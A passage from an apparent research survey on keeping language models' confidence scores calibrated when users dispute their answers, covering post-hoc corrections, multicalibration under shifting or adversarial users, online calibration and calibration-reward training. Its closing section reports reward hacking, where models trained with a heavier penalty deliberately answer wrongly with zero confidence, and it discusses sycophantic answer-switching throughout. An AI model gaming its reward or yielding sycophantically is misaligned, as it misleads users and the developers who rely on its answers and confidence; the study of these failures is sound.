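A correction also gives a right answer and a wrong one the same confidence if they have the same raw score and belong to the same groups. More labels would make that confidence more accurate, but wouldn't distinguish the two answers.

AUROC, the usual measure of separation, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Applying a rising curve to the scores, such as the usual Platt curve, keeps answers in the same order, so it can't change AUROC. Tran measured how AUROC and ECE changed for Qwen2.5-7B on 195 trivia questions when the user disputed the answer and proposed a wrong alternative.

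| Signal | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Probe trained on first answers | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

A good correction could reduce the ECE in every row to nearly zero, but only P(True) would then separate right answers from wrong ones well. The two signals performed about equally well on the first answers, so a developer who tested them only before pushback could easily pick likelihood, the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues measured an ECE of 38% for P(True) after pushback with the same model and dataset, but an error of that kind is often correctable. However, the evidence for P(True) comes from one model and from users who were always wrong.

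*BrokenMath* (2025), a benchmark of sycophancy in theorem proving, tested whether a model's reported confidence could identify its sycophantic answers. For o4-mini, sycophancy did not consistently rise or fall with confidence, so neither a single confidence threshold nor a logistic curve would work well. Histogram binning could fit an irregular relationship, but it needs enough labels in every bin.

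### A corrected number beside uncorrected words

Post-hoc correction doesn't change the text of the reply, so a model can still write "You're right, I apologise" beside a confidence of 0.08. In *Room to Reconsider*, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies to pushback with a concession, although it abandoned only 20% of its right answers. Alnasser and colleagues warn that users may mistake an apology for a correction and accept an answer that the model never reconsidered.

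It isn't clear how much an accurate confidence score would help these users. In the small check with six graduate students, those who saw no confidence score rated explanations that followed a wrong suggestion 0.39 points more persuasive, on a five-point scale, than explanations without one. When the students saw the model's stated confidence, they rated the explanations that followed a wrong suggestion 0.21 points less persuasive than the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

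### Does sycophancy training leave errors that correction can't remove?

In one experiment, correction appeared to work less well on a model that had learned to be sycophantic. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, plus up to 0.5 for words such as "definitely". A control model learned from correct trivia answers instead. Sahoo then ran both models and the original on 1,000 MMLU questions, using 200 to fit a correction and 800 to test it.

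| Model | ECE before correction, 1,000 questions | ECE after correction, 800 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 0.060 |
| Control | 0.099 | 0.037 |
| Trained for sycophancy | 0.103 | 0.042 |

Sycophancy training raised ECE by 0.006 relative to the original model (p = 0.38). A difference at least this large would arise 38% of the time even if the training had no effect on calibration. Before training, the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo suggests that this resistance explains the small effect.

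Sahoo interprets the gap in ECE after correction, 0.042 for the sycophantic model against 0.037 for the control, as damage that the correction could not undo. But the original model, which had no sycophancy training, ended with a larger error than either. The gap is also small compared with the changes from fitting the correction on a different share of the questions. When that share rose from 20% to 30%, the control's ECE went from 0.037 to 0.051. With only 5%, the sycophantic model did better than the control, at 0.077 against 0.108. These results all come from one model and one random seed.

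The results fit the opposite conclusion at least as well, since the correction removed about 60% of the sycophantic model's calibration error on the 800 test questions. They also provide little evidence about pushback, because the test prompts contained no user opinion. The experiment tested whether sycophancy training harms calibration in general, and any such harm was too small to detect.

Unlike the other corrections, Sahoo's matrix scaling adjusts the probabilities of all four options together, so it can change which option has the highest probability. With this correction, the sycophantic model's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.3%.

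### Using confidence to choose what to do

The strongest reply to the lost-answers example is that software can withhold a bad answer, return to the first one, or use the confidence score while the model is writing, rather than just display the bad answer with a low score.

**Abstention** is the simplest option. The software withholds every answer with confidence below a threshold, here 0.70, and the benefit depends on how the answers are grouped. If all 500 answers given after pushback are in one group with confidence 0.50, the software withholds them all, including the 250 correct ones. If kept and changed answers are in separate groups, it withholds only the changed ones, and 92% of the answers users see are correct. Users still don't see the 220 correct answers that the model changed under pushback.

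Asking the model to decide when to abstain works less well. Tran tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions where it had repeated its answer when asked again, and told it to reply "ABSTAIN" if it wasn't confident. It abstained on 94% of the 81 questions it had gotten wrong, but also on 62% of the 114 it had gotten right. If its remaining right answers stayed right, accuracy rose from 58% to about 90% on the questions it answered, but those were only about a quarter of the total.

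**Keeping the first answer** can recover correct answers that abstention can't. In the example, the model changes its answer in 250 conversations. The first answer is right in 220 of them and the new one in 20. Always restoring the first answer would bring the total back to 450 correct answers, but this is the same as ignoring the user and loses the 20 good corrections. With perfect knowledge of which changes to accept, the total would be 470.

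*Room to Reconsider* gives a rule for when ignoring pushback pays. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $k$ the share of right answers that the model abandons, and $c$ the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Pushback changes accuracy by

$$(1-a)\,c - a\,k,$$

so keeping the first answer is better when $a$ is above $c/(c+k)$. In the example, $k$ is 49% and $c$ is 40%, so the break-even accuracy is 45%, far below the actual 90%. For Qwen3-4B with long replies on MMLU, the break-even point was 76% and first-answer accuracy was 66%, so a policy of always restoring the first answer would have cost nearly six points.

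A developer could apply the rule separately at each level of confidence in the first answer, after measuring $c$ and $k$ at that level. This would probably bring some gain at the top of the range, since Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of the right answers to which it had assigned at least 90% confidence. But choosing case by case has proved difficult. *Room to Reconsider* tested a change to the model's activations that made it more likely to keep its answer, and applied it only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. In tests without room to reason, accuracy rose by no more than 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.0 for Qwen3-8B. With a perfect classifier, the gains would have been 6.9 and 1.5 points. The actual classifier had an AUROC of 0.81, yet it achieved almost none of the possible gain for Qwen3-4B.

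**Recording confidence before the user objects** has worked better. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) describes a method in which a model working on a task lists its main claims before it reads the user's reply, with its evidence and its confidence in each. If the complaint is vague and the model's confidence in the work is at least 0.5, it keeps the work and asks what failed. If the complaint is specific, the model checks it, and if confidence is also below 0.5, it fixes the problem.

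Bui tested this with five Gemini models that reviewed computer code. The share of correct judgements that the models reversed after mistaken complaints fell from 12.2% to 0.02%. In a separate test with reports and calculations, the models spoiled 55% of the good drafts after mistaken complaints under the standard method, 45% when they wrote the record after reading the complaint, and 12% when they wrote it before. Complaints lowered the models' confidence by about the same amount whether the work was right or wrong, so confidence measured afterwards was a poor guide to which complaints were valid. This suggests that a corrector should also use the confidence from before the complaint.

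A model would make some of these gains just by rejecting every hint, so Bui also used 476 difficult academic questions on which half of the users' hints were correct. The average of the rates at which models rejected wrong hints and accepted correct ones rose from 57–72% for the standard models to 63–79% with the correction. These tests used the models' confidence numbers without calibrating them. In code review, a rule against editing anything above a fixed confidence level stopped models from fixing real bugs. Calibrated numbers might make such a rule safer, but nobody seems to have tried combining the two.

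**ConfChat**, from Zhang and colleagues, uses MTCal's confidence to choose each token of the answer. At every step it takes the five most likely tokens, asks MTCal for the confidence $c$ that goes with each, and combines this with the model's own probability $p$ for the token:

$$s = 0.4\,p + 0.6\,c.$$

At the first turn, ConfChat picks the token with the highest score. At later turns it merges the current candidates with those from the first turn. A token that appears in both sets gets the sum of its two scores, and any other token keeps its single score.

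Suppose the first answer begins with "Henry", with $p = 0.5$ and $c = 0.7$, for a score of 0.62. After an objection, "Henry" has $p = 0.2$ and $c = 0.6$, for a score of 0.44. A new candidate, "John", has $p = 0.7$ and $c = 0.5$, for a score of 0.58. The model alone would now choose "John". ConfChat adds the two scores for "Henry" to get 1.06, which is higher than 0.58, so it keeps "Henry".

ConfChat raised accuracy by an average of 1.3% at the first turn, before any pushback, and kept it relatively stable as users kept objecting. It did better than a prompt warning the model that users might mislead it, and better than a method that added the confidence score to the conversation. It requires extra computation because MTCal has to evaluate five candidates for every token.

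The scoring rule also favours the first answer more than calibrated confidence alone would justify. A token that appears only at the current turn can score at most 1, so no new token could have beaten "Henry" at 1.06, even with full confidence from both the model and MTCal. ConfChat may therefore reject a user's correct answer if it wasn't among the model's earlier candidates. The experiments couldn't have shown this problem, because seven of the eight objections named no answer and the other was meant to propose a wrong one.

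MTCal's calibration also does not automatically extend to the answers that ConfChat produces. The researchers trained the probe on complete answers the model had chosen on its own, whereas ConfChat applies it to unfinished answers and favours the candidates with the highest confidence. Some of those candidates score highly because the probe has overestimated how likely they are to be correct, so the selected answers will tend to be less accurate than their confidence suggests. A developer who uses confidence to choose answers would need to check its calibration again on the selected answers.

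## Unfamiliar and adversarial users

The guarantees for a fitted correction assume that new conversations resemble the calibration data. Detommaso and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees "do not hold for adversarially generated prompts". The assumption can also fail when users aren't hostile. If a developer fits a correction to conversations with a company's own staff and then opens the system to the public, the new users will know different things, ask different questions and object for different reasons.

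Multicalibration can keep a model's confidence accurate under some changes in its users. But that confidence can be very inaccurate if users become less reliable, seek out questions the model gets wrong, misrepresent themselves, or react to the confidence number.

### When only the mix of conversations changes

In the running example, the corrected confidence was 0.90 without pushback, 0.60 after tentative pushback and 0.40 after confident pushback. These three kinds of conversation made up 50%, 25% and 25% of the calibration data. If they made up 20%, 20% and 60% on a more argumentative site, and the model's accuracy in each kind stayed the same, overall accuracy would fall from 70% to 54%.

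| Confidence fitted on the old mix | Average confidence on the new site | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 for every answer | 0.70 | 16 points too high |
| 0.90 without pushback, 0.50 with it | 0.58 | 4 points too high |
| 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.54 | None |

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, proved a general version of this result. Let $w(x)$ be the frequency of conversation $x$ among the new users divided by its frequency in the calibration data. In the example it is 0.4, 0.8 and 2.4 for the three kinds. If the visible features of a conversation predict correctness in the same way in both populations, then

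$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\,y-\hat p\,] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[\,w(x)\,(y-\hat p)\,\bigr].$$

If the groups don't overlap and $w$ is constant within each one, the right-hand side is a weighted sum of the groups' errors, which multicalibration has already made small. The developer needs no data from the new users. If the groups only partly capture the shift, the theorem has an extra error term for the mismatch.

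The theorem covers only average confidence, for which multiaccuracy is enough. Calibration at every confidence level is harder to preserve when groups overlap. In an earlier example, answers with confidence 0.50 were right 60% of the time when users both claimed certainty and named an answer, and 40% of the time when they did only one of these. Each group was calibrated because the two errors cancelled. If every new user does both, these answers are right 60% of the time and the groups are no longer calibrated. Adding each group reweighted by $w$ to the collection prevents this, as Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) describe in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) also has a theorem on when multicalibration carries over to a new population.

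Kim, Kern and colleagues tested the idea on two US health surveys. They trained a model on one survey, where 28% of people died within 15 years, and used it to estimate the death rate in the other, where the true figure was 18%. The estimate was off by 1.1 percentage points without multicalibration and 0.5 with it, compared with 2.4 for a standard method that reweights the old data to resemble the new population. Multicalibration cut the error from 6.0 points to 1.8 among people aged 18 to 24, but raised it from 0.5 to 2.2 among those over 75. In a second test, on voting, a version that used decision trees to find its groups did well when the shift between populations followed a decision tree and much worse when it followed a logistic curve, so the choice of groups mattered in practice too.

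### Users who become less reliable

The forecasting experiments used two simulated populations of users. In the first, users who say they are 80% sure are right 80% of the time. In the second, stated certainty is unrelated to accuracy, and users who say they are 80% sure are right only 50% of the time. If a model always adopts the user's answer and the developer fits its correction to the first population, its confidence in these answers will be 30 points too high in the second, even though the context group is the same. More calibration data from the first population wouldn't reveal the error.

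This is concept shift, a change in how often answers are right given the same visible features. Covariate shift is a change only in how common those features are. Wu and colleagues point out that under concept shift no single predictor is best for every population. They instead aim for confidence that no rescaling could improve much in any of the populations considered. To achieve this, they let the weights that define groups depend on the outcome as well as on visible features. In effect, the method searches for information that predicts correctness equally well in every population and ignores the rest.

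That can make the model's confidence less accurate. Suppose half the users in each simulated population say they are 80% sure and half say 20%. The table gives the Brier score for two ways of setting confidence.

| Confidence | Statements are accurate | Statements mean nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or 0.20, as the user says | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 for everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A confidence of 0.50 is calibrated in both populations, but nobody can use it any longer to tell which answers to trust. The developer also needs labelled conversations from both populations to find this solution, so it doesn't protect against new kinds of users. The weights also can't depend on the outcome in every possible way. If correctness were a group, only a perfect predictor would be multicalibrated, and "the user is right" can't be a group for the same reason.

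### Users who look for the model's weak spots

A user can also keep asking whichever questions in a group the model is overconfident about. In Fedorova and colleagues' computer-security example, the model's confidence was accurate for the topic as a whole but about 26 points too high on questions where its reasoning treated several answers as plausible.

The user may simply be a specialist whose work involves many hard cases. A hostile user can reduce the model's accuracy at confidence 0.75 to zero by repeating one question that it answers incorrectly with that confidence.

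Strictly speaking, this is a change in the mix of questions, not in reliability. A change in reliability can happen within any group the developer defines, but a finer group would fix a change in the mix. A persistent user can then look inside the finer group for questions where the model's confidence is inaccurate. Splitting groups further eventually leaves one question and one answer in each. As Detommaso and colleagues note, the probability that a single fixed answer is correct may be 0 or 1, so a calibrated corrector would have to determine whether the answer is correct.

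### False claims of expertise or certainty

Confidence for a group such as "the user claims to be a doctor" is calibrated to everyone who made that claim in the calibration data, including any who lied. Suppose the model's final answers were right 90% of the time for 900 real doctors and 50% of the time for 100 pretenders, so accuracy for the group was 86%. If there are later 900 of each, accuracy falls to 70%, and a confidence of 0.86 is 16 points too high for the group and 36 points too high for the pretenders.

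Users have a reason to claim expertise they lack if doing so makes the model more likely to agree with them or raises the confidence displayed beside their answer. They can also stay out of a group, for example by sounding less certain than they are.

A developer can base the group on verified credentials instead. If more users then claim credentials they lack, the unverified group grows, and multicalibration can withstand that change in the mix. A user's stated certainty is harder to verify. The developer can ignore it, but loses useful information if most users are honest, as the table above shows.

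### When the displayed number changes who objects

People who see a high confidence may not object unless they have good evidence that the answer is wrong, which would make their objections stronger evidence of an error. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with confidence 0.90, of which 900 are right, and keeps its answer when challenged. The rates of objection in this example are invented.

| Confidence number | Right answers disputed | Wrong answers disputed | Accuracy of disputed answers |
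|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 180 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 75% |
| Displayed | 45 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 47% |

A developer who collected calibration data with the number hidden would give disputed answers a confidence of 0.75. Once the system displayed the number, that confidence would be 28 points too high, even though the users and the model had not changed.

Collecting the data while users can see the confidence number is better, but refitting the correction changes that number, which may again change who objects. The process might settle after a few rounds, but it isn't guaranteed to. The calibration experiments described so far used scripted suggestions and objections, so they can't measure this effect.

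### Evidence that prompts can shift confidence

A correction can also fail because something in the prompt has changed the model's raw confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) studied attacks designed to lower the confidence that models state in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, mostly using Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5. The attacks reduced average confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answers too. Even subtle changes that kept a prompt's meaning could have an effect, and most of the common defences failed or made things worse.

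Those attacks aimed to make models less confident. Overconfidence is the greater danger with sycophancy, and it can arise without an optimised attack. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) tested three open models on 3,000 questions in all, giving them passages that contained plausible errors. The models often gave consistently wrong answers, with little sign of uncertainty.

A post-hoc correction uses the raw signal as input, so both problems can affect it. If misleading text raises the raw confidence of a wrong answer from 0.50 to 0.90, the correction will treat it like other answers at 0.90, most of which may be right. Adding a group for conversations that contain outside documents could help if the errors are common enough to appear in the calibration data. Neither study tested a correction with groups, and both used models that are now old.

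### Updating the correction after every answer

Online multicalibration drops the assumption that future conversations resemble past ones. Instead of fitting a correction once, the corrector keeps learning while the system is in use. Each answer is one round:

1. The corrector reads the conversation and assigns probabilities to one or more possible confidence values.
2. The world, or an adversary, settles whether the answer is correct.
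3. The corrector draws one of the values at random and displays it.
4. The corrector learns whether the answer was correct and updates its records.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) define the guarantee in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*. For any sequence of conversations and outcomes, the total calibration error over $T$ rounds must grow more slowly than $T$, so the average error per round approaches zero.

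The random draw is essential. If an adversary could predict the stated confidence, it could make the answer wrong whenever the confidence was 0.50 or more and right whenever the confidence was lower. Every stated confidence would then be off by at least 50 percentage points.

One algorithm that Farina and Perdomo analyse goes back to work by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer in 2005. Applied to context groups, it keeps a record of past errors at each confidence level in each group. For a new conversation, it computes a score for every level $p$:

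$$S(p) = \sum_{g}\ \sum_{i}\,(y_i - p).$$

The outer sum runs over the groups that contain the new conversation, and the inner sum runs over earlier conversations in group $g$ that received confidence $p$. A positive score means that answers given confidence $p$ were right at a rate higher than $p$.

Suppose the user has objected and claims to be certain, so the conversation belongs to two groups:

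| Confidence | Right after objections | Right after claims of certainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 33 of 50, or 3 more than implied | 13 of 20, or 1 more | +4 |
| 0.70 | 27 of 40, or 1 fewer than implied | 13 of 20, or 1 fewer | −2 |

The corrector displays 0.60 with probability 1/3 and 0.70 with probability 2/3, so that the two scores average to zero. The product $S(p)(y-p)$ measures how much the new outcome adds to the earlier errors. Its expected value is 0.13 whether the answer is right or wrong, so an adversary gains nothing by choosing the outcome. If the corrector always displayed 0.60, a right answer would add 1.6, and if it always displayed 0.70, a wrong answer would add 1.4. The 0.13 would be smaller if the levels were closer together.

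The guarantee covers less reliable users, difficult questions and false claims, because these only change the sequence of conversations. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) allows the adversary to use the past, the current context and the announced probabilities, but not the confidence number just drawn. Displaying that number can still influence who objects next, because the answer it describes is already written and the user's objection starts a new round. The guarantee fails if the number can affect whether that same answer is correct, which could happen if software used the number to choose the answer, or if the number was meant to predict how the conversation would end.

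The guarantee also holds only on average over time. If users are right 80% of the time for 1,000 rounds and 50% for the next 1,000, a constant confidence of 0.65 is calibrated over the whole period but wrong by 15 points in each half. The developer can prevent this by adding a group for each week or month, since the date is always known, but each new group then provides fewer rounds of data.

### How quickly the error shrinks

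A simple argument gives the usual rate of $T^{2/3}$. If the corrector uses $m$ confidence levels, rounding to them adds a total error of up to about $T/m$. If each level occurs $T/m$ times, the number of right answers at each level differs from its expected value by about $\sqrt{T/m}$ due to chance, which adds up to $\sqrt{mT}$ over all levels. The two errors balance when $m$ is about $T^{1/3}$, and each is then about $T^{2/3}$.

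*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no algorithm can do better in general. The hard case has about $T^{1/3}$ kinds of conversation, with accuracies spaced evenly between 25% and 75%, and the corrector can see the true accuracy each time. There are only three groups: answers displayed with confidence well above the true accuracy, answers displayed with confidence well below it, and the rest. A corrector that often departs from the true accuracy builds up error in the first two groups, but if it reports the true accuracy, its answers are spread over so many confidence levels that chance errors reach $T^{2/3}$ in the third.

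This sequence doesn't react to the corrector. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) calls this kind of adversary oblivious, meaning that it can't use the forecaster's past predictions. The slow rate can therefore occur even when users don't adapt to the corrector.

A total error of $T^{2/3}$ means an average error of about $T^{-1/3}$. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors, and its last two columns use rates from Huang and colleagues.

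| Rounds | Confidence in one answer, worst case | Probabilities for four options, worst case | Accuracy never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.001 |

Huang and colleagues' algorithm achieves the faster rate in the last column without being set up in advance for an easy sequence. Real conversations are unlikely to produce such easy sequences, because accuracy varies with the question.

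The lower bound with three groups doesn't apply to groups that depend only on the context, such as "the user has objected twice". If the number of such groups is fixed, the corrector can run a separate ordinary calibration algorithm for each combination of groups. The best known rate for ordinary calibration is only barely better than $T^{2/3}$. If the number of context groups grows with the cube of $\log T$, the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound applies again.

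Separate algorithms have a practical advantage for rare groups. If total error is limited to $T^{2/3}$, the limit after a million rounds is 10,000. A group with 1% of the conversations has only 10,000 rounds, so all of its confidence numbers could be completely wrong without exceeding the limit. If the group has its own algorithm, the limit is based on the group's 10,000 rounds alone and is about 0.05 per round. Splitting the group into eight equally common combinations, each with its own algorithm, raises this to about 0.09.

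These results are theorems about worst cases. A more modest option is to update a Platt curve after every outcome. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) combines these updates with a second step that keeps confidence calibrated even on adversarial sequences. The goal is overall calibration, so errors in different contexts could still cancel out.

### Late, missing and false labels

Online methods need to learn whether each answer was right. A user who asks about a diagnosis may not find out for months, and the corrector has to keep producing numbers in the meantime. Farina and Perdomo give what they believe is the first analysis of online multicalibration with delays. For a simpler measure of error, based on a fixed set of features, their bound on the total is proportional to

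$$\sqrt{T + \sum_{t} d_t},$$

where $d_t$ is the delay in round $t$, with 1 meaning no wait. Over 10,000 rounds, a delay of 100 rounds for every label raises the average error from about 0.014 to 0.10, ignoring constants. The average still approaches zero if the total delay grows more slowly than $T^2$. Delays matter more when users are hostile. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) found that they multiply the loss in adversarial problems but only add to it when outcomes are random.

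People may check only the answers with low confidence and accept the rest, so the corrector gets no labels for high-confidence answers. Farina and Perdomo compare this to a lender who finds out whether people repay only if they get a loan. In a small, random share of rounds, their algorithm makes a prediction that ensures the outcome is observed, and it gives those outcomes extra weight. For an assistant, it would be simpler to have experts grade a random 1% of answers and count each one 100 times. This doesn't change the confidence shown to users, but the estimates are much noisier than if every answer had a label.

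Their guarantee assumes that the prediction alone determines whether the outcome is visible. It doesn't cover users who report an answer only when they find a mistake, because whether the outcome is visible then depends on whether the answer was right. Having experts grade a random sample of answers avoids this problem too.

False labels are worse than missing ones because the corrector will learn to match them, as it would match labels from a sycophantic judge. If half of the answers in a group are right, and users approve all of those plus 40% of the wrong ones, confidence will settle at 0.70 instead of 0.50, no matter how many rounds follow. The guarantee still holds for any sequence of labels, but it only ensures that confidence matches the labels, even when they are false.

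Combining several people's reports doesn't necessarily protect against dishonest ones. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) analyses labellers who misreport their preferences to influence a model. Taking the median of their reports, a standard defence against dishonesty, leaves an average loss that never disappears. This result concerns preferences rather than calibration.

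False labels can worsen a group's average calibration error by no more than their share of the group's labels. For 200 false labels, the limit is 0.2 percentage points in a group with 100,000 labels and 20 percentage points in a group with 1,000. Small groups, such as users who claim a rare expertise, are therefore the easiest to corrupt, and developers most need labels for them from someone other than the user.

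## Training a model to stay calibrated under pushback

A post-hoc correction changes only the confidence number. Training can also change which answers a model gives up, so it might keep the model from abandoning some correct answers under pushback. Researchers have developed rewards for accurate confidence and, separately, ways to train models on persuasion and suggestions. No published study appears to have combined the two by training with a calibration reward on conversations where users object.

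### A reward for correct answers and accurate confidence

Training usually gives a reasoning model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-supported answer, and a wrong answer gets 0 however confident the model was. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out a similar flaw in most benchmarks, which give "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake.

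A scoring rule grades a stated probability against the outcome. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Squared error is proper. By the earlier decomposition of the Brier score, if an answer has probability $p$ of being correct and the model states confidence $q$, the expected squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is lowest at $q = p$.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built a training method called RLCR on this rule. With $y = 1$ for a correct answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

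$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

Its expected value is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The best confidence is therefore $p$, and the best expected reward is $p^2$. An answer that is 90% likely to be correct has a best expected reward of 0.81, compared with 0.09 for one that is 30% likely to be correct. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating the true probability that it is correct.

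The table applies this to the earlier example of a two-option question, where the model is 80% confident and a user of known accuracy disagrees. It gives the best expected reward for each choice.

| Accuracy of the user who disagrees | Keep the answer | Switch to the user's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 95% | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The model gets more reward for resisting the weaker users and accepting the reliable user's correction. It gets less if it states unjustified confidence after switching answers. If it adopted the 70% user's answer and still stated 0.80 confidence, its expected reward would be about −0.05.

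Here $p$ is the probability given everything in the conversation. A model that earned the maximum reward in every conversation would therefore be calibrated in every context it could recognise, including all the pushback groups suggested earlier. Actual training won't reach that maximum, and what the model learns depends on the users in the training data. If simulated users were always wrong, the best policy would be to ignore them, and the model would then give poor, overconfident answers to real users who were often right.

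### Results of the calibration reward

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer normally depends on two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence number. The researchers then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets.

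| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.38 |
| Correctness reward, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

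RLCR greatly improved calibration on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward. Prompting the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis.

The classifier, a post-hoc method, is a second 7B model trained to predict whether the first one's answers are correct. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, and when the researchers trained on mathematics instead, both had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics questions. RLCR had a modest advantage on unfamiliar datasets, but its error of 21 points there is still large. The ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA is an average over questions with different amounts of evidence, so errors in opposite directions could cancel. None of these tests included a user who disagreed.

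*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the RLCR reward from the decision whether to answer. Suppose software withholds an answer when the model's confidence $q$ is below a threshold $t$, and the score is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for withholding. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score is $2q-q^2$ for a correct answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, as in RLCR. Users with different tolerances for error can therefore apply their own thresholds to the same confidence number.

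The researchers trained a 4B model on mathematics, and its calibration error on factual questions was similar to those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the model was much less accurate. They also tried a simpler approach, putting the threshold in the prompt and training the model to abstain accordingly, but the model hardly responded to the threshold and abstained too often even when guessing carried no penalty.

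### Why training can fall short of the best reward

Damani and colleagues' theorem describes the policy that earns the most reward. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the reward encourages calibration but does not guarantee it, so developers still have to check the trained model on held-out data.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that when a model is overconfident, the training step that most improves accuracy partly opposes the one that most improves calibration. The proof assumes that confident answers are correct more often than hesitant ones. Under that assumption, training for accuracy makes confident answers more common, which raises average confidence, but calibration requires it to fall. Models are often overconfident after an objection, so training on pushback could run into this conflict.

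Another problem is that confidence can become better calibrated but less useful for separating correct answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested RLCR and two related methods. The Brier score and ECE improved during training, but AUROC, which measures this separation, fell. The models tried few different confidence values for each question, so there were few values to compare by reward. Adding a stage of supervised fine-tuning beforehand, called CalibSFT, doubled the number of values they tried and improved all three measures without reducing accuracy.

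Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can improve calibration but reduce accuracy. In Damani and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a short stage of supervised fine-tuning lowered ECE on unfamiliar datasets from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those datasets fell from 51% to 44%.

### Rewards that a model can game

A small change to the reward can make deliberate mistakes worthwhile. Suppose the calibration penalty has weight $k$, so that the reward is $y - k(q-y)^2$. With accurate confidence, the expected reward is

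$$p - kp(1-p).$$

For $k = 1$, the expected reward is $p^2$, which is never negative. For $k = 2$, it is $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and one half. An answer that is 40% likely to be correct then has an expected reward of −0.08, but a model can get zero by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards on a similar version of HotpotQA and measured its accuracy on questions of varying difficulty.

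| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR's reward ($k=1$) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Double calibration penalty ($k=2$) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus a logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The relative loss was largest on hard questions, where honest attempts had the lowest expected reward. Some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The double penalty had little effect on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to almost zero on another. A reward that can be gamed may therefore look safe when tested on only one set of problems.

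Tan and colleagues also proved a general condition for avoiding the problem. The scoring rule must be proper, and a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one even at the lowest confidence. RLCR's reward only just meets this condition, because correct and wrong answers both earn zero at a confidence of 0. The survey's version of RLCR gives correctness a weight of $\alpha$, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and calibration a weight of $1-\alpha$. By the calculation above, a model can earn more reward by making deliberate mistakes whenever $\alpha$ is below one half.

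Gaming could be especially harmful under pushback because the model is often unlikely to be correct on disputed questions. With the double penalty, a model could respond to an objection by agreeing with an answer that is almost certainly wrong and giving it a confidence of 0, which would make the model well calibrated but completely sycophantic. This is a prediction from the formula, since Tan and colleagues did not test objections.

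Developers more worried about overconfidence can choose a reward that penalises it more heavily than underconfidence but still gives the model the highest expected reward for stating the true probability. Tan and colleagues built several such rewards, and models trained with them generally became less overconfident without learning to give wrong answers on purpose.

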